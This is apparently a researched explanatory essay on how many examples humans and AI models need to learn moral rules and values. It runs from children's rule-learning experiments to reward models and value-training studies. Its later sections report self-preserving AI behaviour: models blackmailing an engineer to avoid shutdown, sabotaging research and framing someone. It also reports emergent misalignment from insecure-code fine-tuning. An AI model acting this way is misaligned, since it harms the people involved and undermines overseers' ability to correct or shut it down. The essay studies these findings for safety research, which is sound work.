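A "don't!" also leaves open whom the rule applies to. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti, in central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from people in villages. Many psychologists attribute such limits to a tribal bias, an assumption from the start that each group has its own rules. Partington and colleagues tested whether people instead infer the limits from the examples they see.

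In the experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants of two imaginary kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each kind wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all of the same kind, were each described as breaking a rule. They judged whether a ribbon-wearer of the other kind was also breaking the rule, and whether a visiting "Zorg" with a ribbon was.

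What varied was how common the four offenders' kind was. If Glerks make up a fifth of the island and the rule covers everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to be Glerks. If Glerks make up four-fifths, it wouldn't be strange at all. The table compares people's answers with the probabilities for a learner that starts undecided between "only this kind" and "everyone" and treats the four offenders as random draws:

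| Offenders' kind as a share of the island | People who applied the rule to the other kind | People who applied it to the visitor | Undecided learner's probability that the rule covers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% | 29% |
| 100% | 71% | 72% | 50% |

The adults' answers changed in the direction the size principle predicts. A tribal bias can't explain that, because the two kinds behaved identically in every version. But people applied the rule to outsiders far more often than the undecided learner would. Partington and colleagues call this a possible inclusivity bias, roughly the opposite of a tribal one.

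An inclusive starting belief doesn't fully explain the numbers, though, because people learned less from the four examples than the mathematics allows. A learner who began about 2.4 to 1 in favour of "everyone" would match the 71 per cent in the last row. In the first row, that learner would apply the rule to the other kind less than 1 per cent of the time, but people did so 28 per cent of the time. Some participants were probably guessing, since one in ten answers in that row was that the rule didn't cover even another ribbon-wearer of the offenders' own kind. Others may not have thought of the four offenders as a random sample.

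Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children over video calls. The offenders' kind made up 20 per cent of the island's population in one version and 80 per cent in the other. Seven- and eight-year-olds used the proportions much as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both versions, although their own descriptions of the rule showed some sensitivity to the proportions. So children may start by applying rules broadly across people and learn to narrow them later.

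Earlier studies had seemed to show the reverse. When researchers told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most children aged 3 to 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. But a general statement about Hibbles is different evidence from four examples of individual offenders. *Is children's norm learning rational?*, an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, argues that researchers had also judged bias by the wrong standard, because they compared children's answers with random guessing, and a child who has good evidence that a rule is narrow should not be guessing.

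### Ten people once or one person ten times

People learning dot patterns did about as well when they saw a few examples repeatedly as when they saw many examples once each. For norms, whether the examples are repeated or varied seems to matter more. In one experiment, 144 people read about a traveller who spent ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In some cities he saw the same woman wearing sunglasses at the bus stop every day, and in others he saw a different woman in sunglasses each day. The experiment used 24 behaviours, including good ones, bad ones and neutral ones such as wearing sunglasses.

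Participants considered a behaviour more morally acceptable when ten people had each done it once than when one person had done it ten times. This result makes sense if people assume that individuals behave consistently, because they would then learn almost nothing new about the wider population from seeing the same person do it again.

A simple model shows how much more an ideal observer could learn from seeing many people than from seeing one person repeatedly. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of wearing sunglasses if that is typical of the city and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, except that one person in ten has the 80 per cent chance either way. Seeing one woman in sunglasses then favours "typical" by about 3 to 1, however often she appears, while seeing ten different women in sunglasses favours it by about 76,000 to 1.

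In teaching, the number of independent sources can therefore matter more than the number of lessons. Pupils learn more about their school when ten teachers each complain about bullying once than when one strict teacher complains ten times, because the repeated complaints mostly reflect that teacher. However, the experiment measured whether people accept a behaviour, not how they learn which cases fall under a concept.

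### Learning whose welfare counts

The experiments so far involved one rule at a time, but people also learn how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Some societies condemn hiring one's brother as nepotism, while others condemn passing him over for a stranger. A child can't learn how their society weighs these interests separately for every pair of people. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of how a child might learn this from scattered observations.

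The model assumes several things in advance. People care about their own welfare and, to varying degrees, about other people's. How much they care about someone depends on six principles, which concern oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one has exchanged favours, and members of a wider circle of cooperators. Each person gives each principle a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a slightly simplified form, the model defines the value of an outcome to person i as:

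value = (1 − γ) × (i's welfare) + γ × Σ αⱼ × (j's welfare)

Here γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself, and αⱼ is the sum of the weights of all the principles that apply between i and another person j.

For example, Maria might put a weight of 0.3 on herself, 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on her own group and 0.1 on all people. Her brother belongs to the last three categories, so his α is 0.7. A stranger from her group has an α of 0.3, and a foreigner 0.1. If she can give her brother 10 units of welfare or the stranger 20, helping her brother has the higher weighted value, 7 compared with 6. If the stranger would gain 30, helping the stranger has the higher value, 9 compared with 7. The model also allows for inconsistent choices, so in close cases like the first, Maria would sometimes help the stranger.

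The learner infers each person's weights from such choices. It starts with information about who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but it also has to infer who has exchanged favours with whom. If Maria helps her brother at the stranger's expense, a high weight on kin becomes more likely. Any one choice could be a lapse, so the learner uses Bayes' rule to combine many choices, which can involve different people and different stakes.

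It also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, and it estimates each group's average along with the individuals' weights. After observing several of Maria's neighbours put kin first, it predicts that the next one will too.

This structure leaves much less to learn. In a society of 20 people, each person could value the other 19 differently, so a learner would have to estimate 380 numbers. With six weights per person, it has to estimate only 120, and because neighbours have similar weights, learning one person's helps with the rest. When Maria has a baby, the learner has a good idea of how she will treat the child before seeing her make any choice about it.

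Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in simulations of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly observed its own relatives and group, as a child would. It quickly worked out their weights and who belonged to the circle of cooperators, but it was slower to detect individual exchanges of favours and remained quite uncertain about the other group. The paper shows no results for fewer than 500 observed decisions, an average of 25 per person. That is few for such a complex problem, but far from learning after one violation. No children took part, so the simulations show only that a learner with these assumptions could succeed.

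People can know what others value without valuing it themselves. In the model, learners move their own weights towards those of the people they care about. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about individuals, so someone who puts little weight on outsiders but grows fond of one may come to value all of them more.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, describes how many Americans came to accept gay people after a child, friend or colleague they already loved came out. May argues that they were resolving an inconsistency in their own attitudes, which is very different from inferring a rule from examples labelled as violations.

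The model is also given each person's gain or loss in welfare as a number, so it can learn whose losses matter but not what makes something a loss. For example, it couldn't be used to determine whether a rumour harms a classmate who never hears it.

### The case for an innate moral grammar

John Mikhail and other moral nativists doubt that children learn moral rules from examples alone. They compare morality to language, where Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out its grammar without innate help. Mikhail's main evidence is how people judge stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is permissible for a bystander to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path.

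Their answers fit the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm used as a means to a good end is worse than equal harm caused only as a side effect. To apply it, a person has to distinguish ends, means and side effects. Mikhail finds it implausible that children learn this from instruction or experience, since hardly anybody teaches it to them.

The philosopher Theresa Lopez, who worked on the 2016 study, replies in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) that ordinary learning may be more powerful than it looks. In a study of word learning, three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, while those who heard it for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. Children could similarly learn moral distinctions from a few contrasts in different settings, such as getting a harsher scolding for taking another child's cookie than for failing to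 share.

Nichols extends the same reasoning to double effect in his book *Rational Rules* (2021), which May reviews. A pupil might make a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing the noise will make the classmate cry. A rule against making people cry on purpose is narrower than a rule against doing anything one knows will make them cry. If all the scoldings a child witnesses are for making people cry on purpose, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

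Nativists have several answers to this:

1. The learner in these accounts already has concepts such as agent, cause, intention and wrong, and nobody has explained how it got them.
2. Showing that children could learn a rule statistically doesn't show that they do. Nativists usually claim that such learning is improbable, not that it is impossible.
3. The experiments teach rules about ribbons and the like. Ordinary morality also includes self-defence, provocation, duress, honest mistakes, negligence and a duty to rescue.

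Negligence is a problem for any theory that only explains narrow rules. As May points out, people often wrong each other without intending harm, by leaving debts unpaid, leaving dishes unwashed or forgetting birthdays. Nichols can reply that learners adopt a wider rule as soon as they see someone blamed for an omission. Participants did this when their training included omissions.

Self-defence is a harder case. "Don't hit people except in self-defence" is narrower than "don't hit people", so the size principle could in theory lead a child to it. If a fifth of the hits that adults would condemn under the wider rule were in self-defence, ten scoldings for unprovoked hits would favour the exception by about 9 to 1, and twenty by about 87 to 1. But if all the scoldings also happened to be for hits with the right hand, the same calculation would favour an exception for the left hand. A child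 who never considers that exception must have some idea of which exceptions are worth considering, and the size principle doesn't supply it.

The two sides therefore agree that children need some prior structure and disagree about where it comes from. Researchers tested for an innate limit on rule learning by trying to teach people perverse rules, rarely found in real life, that forbid allowing an outcome but permit causing it deliberately. Participants were biased against such rules. The bias had a modest effect when they saw only violations, but the effect was no longer significant once the evidence drew attention to the full range of possible violations. This counts against a firm innate barrier to learning such rules, but it leaves open how people acquire the concepts of causing and allowing.

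How we should count examples depends on where children's expectations about rules come from. If they are born expecting rules to be narrow, one scolding may be enough to teach a new one. If they learned to expect this from a hundred earlier rules, a new rule takes one example only because they had already learned most of what they needed from the earlier ones.

### Narrow rules and broad concepts

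All these learners began with only a few possibilities to choose between. Participants in the paint problem had to decide whether a rule covered only doing something or also allowing it, and those in the island problem had to decide whether it covered one kind of creature or everyone. As calculated earlier, a learner needs ten perfectly chosen examples to identify the right rule among 1,000 candidates, but only one to decide between two. Prior structure reduces the number of examples needed by ruling out most candidates in advance, however varied the cases are.

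Harm isn't a rule of this kind. A child who has learned not to hit, bite, push or snatch knows four narrow rules, each from very few examples, and may still not know that fraud is wrong. If the child treats all the scoldings as examples of one category, the size principle makes matters worse, because with each scolding that isn't about fraud, it seems more likely that the category excludes fraud.

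People could learn moral rules from fewer examples if they knew what the rules were for. *Learning social rules* argues that people shouldn't treat moral rules as arbitrary, and compares them to the formula for the area of a parallelogram. A pupil who sees that the formula works because a parallelogram can be rearranged into a rectangle can tell where else the idea applies. Similarly, a child who sees that the rules against hitting and snatching protect people from being worse off could extend them to fraud, and even to standing by while somebody drowns, without an example of either.

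In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) also link people's reliance on moral rules to what they have learned from how choices turned out. A person who follows a rule and sees it hurt someone learns from that outcome without anybody labelling the case.

But both routes require a learner who can recognize when someone has been harmed. The participants in *Unspoken Rules* could already do that, since they became more cautious about potentially harmful actions that no rule mentioned. They had the concept of harm before the study began, and none of these experiments measured how many examples they had needed to acquire it.

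## How many examples does a machine need to learn a value?

Unlike the people in those experiments, a machine may start without a concept of harm. A machine with no knowledge of the world has to build the concept from its examples and learn which features to compare. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT starts with a great deal of knowledge, because developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Teaching such a model a value mostly means picking out a concept it already represents and getting it to act on that concept.

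A learner can pick out a concept from a list of candidates with very few examples. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 are enough to find one concept among a million. A learner that has to build the concept has no such list, and may need separate examples of each rare kind of harm.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimated how many examples a machine would need to learn complex values by watching how people behave. It relied on a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, a machine watches an expert, such as a skilled driver, and tries to do as well as the expert by working out what the expert wants. They assumed the following:

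- The machine already has a list of k features that might matter, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. At every step, each feature has a score from 0 to 1.
- The expert's reward at each step is a weighted sum of these scores. The machine doesn't know the weights, but it knows that their sizes add up to at most 1.
- Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, the machine in effect looks about 100 steps ahead.
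- The machine can find the best way to behave for any set of weights it considers.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the machine will probably do almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in total reward, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The post set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and compared simple values, with 10 features, to complex ones, with 1,000. The formula then gives these numbers of demonstrations:

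| How far ahead the machine looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concluded that we are doomed if machines need 20 billion demonstrations, but that the task might be feasible if human values have few dimensions, since that would cut the number by a factor of 177. It argued that human values probably do have few dimensions, because evolution could shape behaviour only through a few simple channels in the brain.

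The arithmetic is right, but the theorem shows only that 20 billion demonstrations are enough, and fewer might also work. The post's standard was also much stricter than intended. It described ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but ε is an amount of reward. With γ at 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. If the machine may fall short by 10 out of 100, the formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and 12,000 for 10.

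A later theorem removes most of the advantage of having few features. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. With the post's settings and no other sources of error, the bound is about 191 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and 108 million for 10, so the saving shrinks from 177-fold to less than twofold. Syed and Schapire believed the same improvement applied to Abbeel and Ng's method.

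The improvement is possible because the machine only needs to estimate how much of each feature the expert's behaviour typically produces. Abbeel and Ng required the errors in all k estimates to be small when combined, so each estimate had to become more precise as k grew. But because the weights add up to at most 1, the loss of reward can't exceed the largest single error. Extra features only make it more likely that one estimate is badly off by chance, and a few more demonstrations offset that.

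Both theorems also assume that the machine is given its features, so they leave out learning the concept itself, which is the most important step for a concept like harm. If one of the features is "somebody has been harmed", the machine already has the concept and only has to learn how much the expert cares about it. If the features omit something the expert cares about, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to how badly the listed features misstate the reward. So even 21 billion is an estimate for learning how much weight to give known concepts, and neither formula gives the number of examples needed to learn a new one.

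### Does one direction make goodness simple?

The post also pointed to evidence from language models that values have few dimensions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to split people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers into thousands of components. In a version with 2,048 components, most of the useful ones among the first 100 came before the 40th. However, nobody checked every component by hand, and the study did not establish whether the late ones were noise or captured finer points.

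A commenter on the post added that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and that a single direction in the model's internal activity often controls this change. The commenter suggested that if a model can represent good and evil along one direction, morality may take up very little space in it.

Another commenter objected that such a direction only records how good the model judges something to be, and that the model needs all its other knowledge to make that judgement. A model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending it one number.

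The first commenter largely accepted this and instead tried to set an upper limit on the size of the whole concept. Some models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) fit into 8 gigabytes. They contain a decent concept of goodness along with much other information, so the concept must take up less than 8 gigabytes. This is true, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so a concept well below the limit could still be very complicated and take billions of labels to learn from scratch.

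The objection also weakens the argument from evolution. As the second commenter pointed out, what a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward signals, so simple rewards in the brain can produce complicated values, just as a simple training goal can produce a complicated language model. The post's author replied that each dimension could need a long description, though not an unlimited one.

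A small number of dimensions therefore helps a learner that already represents those dimensions. The post suggested a test for such a learner. If people's values have about ten dimensions, its predictions of what a person will choose should improve until it has seen roughly 150 of that person's choices, and then level off.

### Learning with human-like similarities

A pretrained model should be able to pick out a value more easily if it represents as similar the same things that people consider similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this for ten qualities of an action, including fairness, honesty and how ethical it is. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. For each quality, they averaged 20 people's ratings of each action on a scale from 0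 to 100. They also asked people how similar the actions were.

The researchers then obtained similarities between the same actions from 20 language models. Sixteen of these turned each description into a point in a similarity space, and the other four, all versions of GPT, rated the similarity of each pair directly. The researchers measured representational alignment as the correlation between a model's and people's rankings of all 1,225 pairs by similarity.

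To test learning, Wynn and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the reward for that option. In each round, a simple learning program chose one of 10 actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a reward very close to people's average rating of that action. The program used similarity scores from one language model to estimate the value of actions it hadn't tried. If stealing candy earned a low reward, for example, it would also avoid actions that scored as similar to stealing candy. After 1,000 rounds, the program stopped learning and had to choose among the other 25 actions.

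Programs that used more human-like similarities earned higher rewards, both while learning and on the new actions, and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50. But when the programs were learning the difficulty of an action, more human-like similarities made no significant difference for new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human-like similarities weren't the best choice, so they don't make every kind of learning easier.

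The evidence on speed comes from simulations with invented actions. In an earlier version of the paper, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) ran more than 2,300 simulations and counted a program as having learned once it chose the most moral available action five times in a row. Across three types of program, those with higher alignment tended to need fewer rounds (correlations between −0.61 and −0.74) and to take fewer immoral actions (between −0.70 and −0.80). Below a certain level of alignment, programs did worse than one that ignored similarity.

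But the simulations made alignment unusually helpful, because they defined two actions as similar if their moral scores were close. A perfectly aligned program therefore started with all the immoral actions already grouped together. The experiment with real descriptions is a fairer test, because it used people's and models' judgments of how similar the actions were in general.

Neither experiment shows whether more varied values take longer to learn. All ten qualities used the same 50 actions, and every program had 1,000 rounds, or an average of 40 ratings for each action it could choose. Researchers could test this with the same data. For each quality, they would calculate how much the ratings differ between actions that people consider similar, then check whether programs needed more rounds to learn the qualities with larger differences.

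Later work suggests that different language models have similar maps of values. Liu and colleagues compared how models represented 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, using four models and two training methods. The average correlation between the maps was 0.84. This doesn't show that the models' maps match people's, since models trained on similar text could share mistakes.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues trained models on 4,000 pairs of answers for each of 49 values. One answer in each pair followed the value more closely than the other, and the training reliably moved the models towards the value. They chose 4,000 in advance, so fewer might have been enough. They had to leave out the other 17 values because public collections contained too few suitable pairs, so some values may be hard to teach by example simply because few examples exist.

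### Predicting one person's values

When people disagree, a model that has learned the average view still has to learn how a particular person differs from it. Research on this often uses reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that a reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

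A learner needs far fewer if it already knows how people tend to differ. *LoRe* (2025) treats each person's taste as a mixture of a small number of scoring functions that everybody shares. If R(c) and R(r) are the lists of scores for two answers and w is a user's list of weights, the chance that the user prefers c to r is:

1 / (1 + e^(−w · (R(c) − R(r))))

Suppose there are only two functions, one for frankness and one for tact, and answer c scores 2 points higher than the other answer on frankness and 1 point lower on tact. A user with weights of 1 for frankness and 0.5 for tact prefers c 82 per cent of the time, while a user with weights of 0.5 and 2 prefers it 27 per cent of the time. The functions are learned from many people's choices, so the model only has to learn the weights for each new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar method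 and adapted its model to a new user using a few dozen ranked pairs.

The model in *P-GenRM* (2026) needed even fewer examples. It predicted users' choices correctly 60 per cent of the time after one example from each user, 65 per cent after two and 73 per cent after three. A fourth example made no difference, but nobody tested a fifth, so three may not be the limit. The users were choosing between chatbot answers, and may have cared more about length or tone than about anything moral.

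A harder test used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and ethics. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave language models some of a respondent's answers and asked them to predict others. The table shows how often they were right about which side of a question the person took, such as being satisfied or dissatisfied with life:

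| Method of prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 45% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only facts such as age and country | 60% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 50 of the person's answers | 61% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's answers | 63% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 74% |
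| A smaller model trained on other people's answers, knowing 200 of the person's | 75% |

The first 50 answers improved GPT-4o's accuracy by about six points, and the next 150 added three. Even with 200 answers, it did slightly worse than a method that ignored the person and always gave the most common answer worldwide, though models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better. Training on data from other people helped most. With the same 200 answers from each person, the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 54 to 75 per cent accuracy after training on about 405,000 examples from other respondents.

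The post's prediction that accuracy levels off at about 150 choices remains untested. The survey figures for 0, 50 and 200 answers are too widely spaced to show whether it levels off there, and *P-GenRM* used at most four.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the level of detail in the training examples matters. They trained some models only on which side people took, and others on finer answers, such as "very" or "somewhat" satisfied. The models trained on finer answers predicted the side almost as well (73 per cent, compared with 74) and the finer answers much better (60 per cent, compared with 44). Recording how harmful each act is, and not just whether it is harmful, should therefore make a model much better at predicting degrees of harm and only slightly worse at predicting whether an act is harmful.

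The variety of people mattered too. A model trained on respondents from Oceania, all of whom lived in New Zealand, did poorly on people from most other continents. A model trained on people from everywhere matched or beat the regional models on their own regions.

### Asking where people disagree

Jiang's team picked a person's known answers at random, but some questions reveal much more than others. If everyone agrees that a post about hidden disabilities expresses concern for others, asking one more person about it teaches a model almost nothing. Epstein and colleagues therefore looked for questions that divide people. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on 19 values. They used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of disagreement, then chose one question for each of the first 25 patterns as the extra questions in the main study.

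The measure of success was the correlation between predicted ratings and a person's own. It was 0.17 for GPT-4o without extra training, and 0.29 after training on the average ratings of 600 posts that people mostly agreed about. Adding each person's 25 answers raised it to 0.33. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from learning what people think on average, and the rest from learning about the individual.

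The 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement. This is limited evidence that people differ in only a few ways, because 51 people can produce at most 50 such patterns, and the largest 25 would account for at least half of the disagreement in any data. A stronger sign of shared structure is that the model adjusted its predictions for humility more than for any other value, even though none of the 25 questions asked about humility. It had learned from other people how answers about caring or tradition go together with views on humility. It is less clear how much these adjustments improved the predictions for humility in particular.

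### Examples, reasons and principles

A model can also have a concept and fail to act on it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. One model wrote that using an executive's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and then did it anyway, so more labelled examples of blackmail would not have helped it recognize what it was doing.

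Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training meant to stop such behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
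| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour hardly helped, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. A similar amount of data that included reasons helped much more. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples of each kind and got similar results, so the amount of data didn't explain the difference.

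One possible reason is that a refusal on its own fits too many rules. The AI might have refused because a company policy forbade it, because it expected to be caught, or because blackmail would hurt someone. Each rule would lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Explaining the refusal eliminates most of them at once, much as a child who knows that rules protect people can extend them to cases nobody has mentioned.

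The advice data worked as well as the largest set of examples, though it had about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the training data was much less like the tests. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no extra training.

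Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles more directly. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to resemble the tests. This cut the rate in the blackmail scenario from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits lasted through later training by trial and error. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers, perhaps because they learn most of their facts from documents during pretraining.

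These results don't show that principles can replace examples. The stories are themselves examples, the model then trained on ordinary conversations, and the principles took up millions of tokens, far more than a list of rules would. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining principles with examples worked best. They say they don't fully understand why documents work so well, and that other companies might get different results.

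For a contested value such as fairness, a principle can at least specify which standard to follow, unlike a mixed set of examples. A model that already understands work, money and shares can use "Divide the money according to the work" to determine how Ana and Bea should share their cake money. It would still need examples, or further principles, for a case where Bea baked less because she was ill.

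Variety in irrelevant details helped the models too. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations that contained harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed. The requests stayed the same, but the model's behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster. The tools may have helped in the same way the extra typefaces helped students learning Chinese characters, by showing the model that a harmful request is still harmful when the setting changes.

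## When a machine learns a value, how far does it extend it?

A model that has learned honesty from medical conversations will also get questions about tax, poetry and its own mistakes. It may fail to apply the lesson there, or apply it where it doesn't belong. If models extend concepts the way people did in the category experiments, one would expect the following:

- Varied examples should lead to broad extension, because people reach further beyond examples that cover a wide range.
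- Uniform examples should lead to narrow extension, and more examples of the same kind should make it narrower still.
- Without contrasting examples, the boundary should end up in the wrong place, because nothing in the training data shows where the category stops.

Recent experiments on language models provide mostly indirect evidence on this, because the researchers usually chose which behaviour to teach but did not control how varied its examples were.

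### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues measured how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. For each of 49 values, they trained a separate copy of each model on that value's pairs of answers, then tested every copy on all 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They repeated the experiment with example conversations instead of pairs.

Many of the 66 values are specific, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise would be tempting, or helping with low-risk requests without refusing over unlikely misuse. For the tests, a language model wrote scenarios in which two of the values called for different actions, and 11,188 of these passed a quality check. The same model then rated how well each response followed the value in question.

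Suppose that a model's average rating for a value is a before training and a′ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generalization score is:

score = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rating rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

For example, a model might start with a rating of 0.6 for honest feedback. If training on a different value, such as resisting pressure to agree with a crowd, raises the rating to 0.8, it has risen by half of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect 1, so the score is 0.5. If training on another value lowers the rating to 0.45, it has fallen by a quarter of its starting level, so the score is −0.25. A score of −1 means the model no longer follows the value at all.

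The average score for the trained value was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and the method, but other values moved too. When Qwen-3-8B was trained on pairs, the trained value had an average score of 0.33, while the untrained values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half the size of the intended effect.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict which values would change together. They first compared the values' written descriptions, using a program that represents sentences as points, with similar sentences closer together. The similarity of two descriptions barely predicted spillover between the values, with a correlation of 0.05.

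A better method used the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations for responses that followed the value and subtracted the average for responses that went against it. The more similar these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to move the model towards the other, with a correlation of 0.45. No measure of this type could have scored above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect tact more than the reverse.

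A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the spillover unexplained. But the gap between 0.45 and 0.05 matters for anyone who writes a constitution, because the model may represent two values as similar even when they look unrelated on paper. The gap also fits the idea that learners extend a concept to whatever they represent as similar. These results can't show whether a value learned from more varied examples extends further, because nobody measured how varied each value's 4,000 pairs were.

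### Six values at once

Another experiment comes closer to varying spread. Liu and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets of six values, always with 2,000 pairs per value. They chose sets that differed in coherence, the average similarity between the six values in the model's activations. A less coherent set has a larger spread.

After training, the researchers tested how firmly each model held its values. They gave the model a request, inserted a reply that violated one of its values as though the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". Models trained on coherent sets were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43 between coherence and robustness. When the researchers measured coherence from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could be chance.

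So the same number of examples produced less stable behaviour when the values were more scattered. This resembles the finding that people learn less from scattered dot patterns, but here the scatter is among six values, not among cases of a single value. The coherent sets may also have shared something else, such as more values that are easy to defend under pressure.

The researchers also used activations to sort 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations with users. They found four groups:

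- attunement, or supporting people's relationships and emotional growth
- rigor, or careful reasoning and good work
- stewardship, or concern for society and for people outside the conversation
- integrity, or professional standards and intellectual honesty

They made this classification with a single model, yet it matched the spillover in their other experiments better than two existing classifications did. In this classification, hurting a user's feelings seems to fall under attunement and endangering a third party under stewardship. People call both harm, so harm may not be one compact category for a model.

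### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

The strongest evidence against the idea that uniform examples teach a narrow concept comes from training models to behave badly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they had discovered by accident, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

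*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Training on insecure code made the model misbehave more on all six tests, by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general one. Results for other models vary, and an earlier team found that such training had no effect on Qwen3-32B.

The effect doesn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single domain. Some of the answers were absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and others were subtly wrong. Every set of wrong advice made the model misbehave broadly, and more so than insecure code did. Training a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also had this effect.

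A learner who followed the size principle wouldn't do this. If "behave badly" covers 1,000 times as many cases as "write insecure code", each example of insecure code favours the narrower concept by 1,000 to one, and three favour it by a billion to one. After 6,000 examples, the learner should have no doubt that it was being taught only to write insecure code.

One possible explanation is that the training doesn't reward a model for learning where its examples came from. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* scored its models only on predicting the answers, not the users' requests. Learning that every request was about code therefore didn't improve a model's score. Like the students with the alien translator, the model needed only a rule that gave the right answers.

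A model trained on insecure code could learn either "behave badly" or "write insecure code", because both predict the training answers well. Which one it learns may depend on which change is easier to make. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mentions an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour limited to one task.

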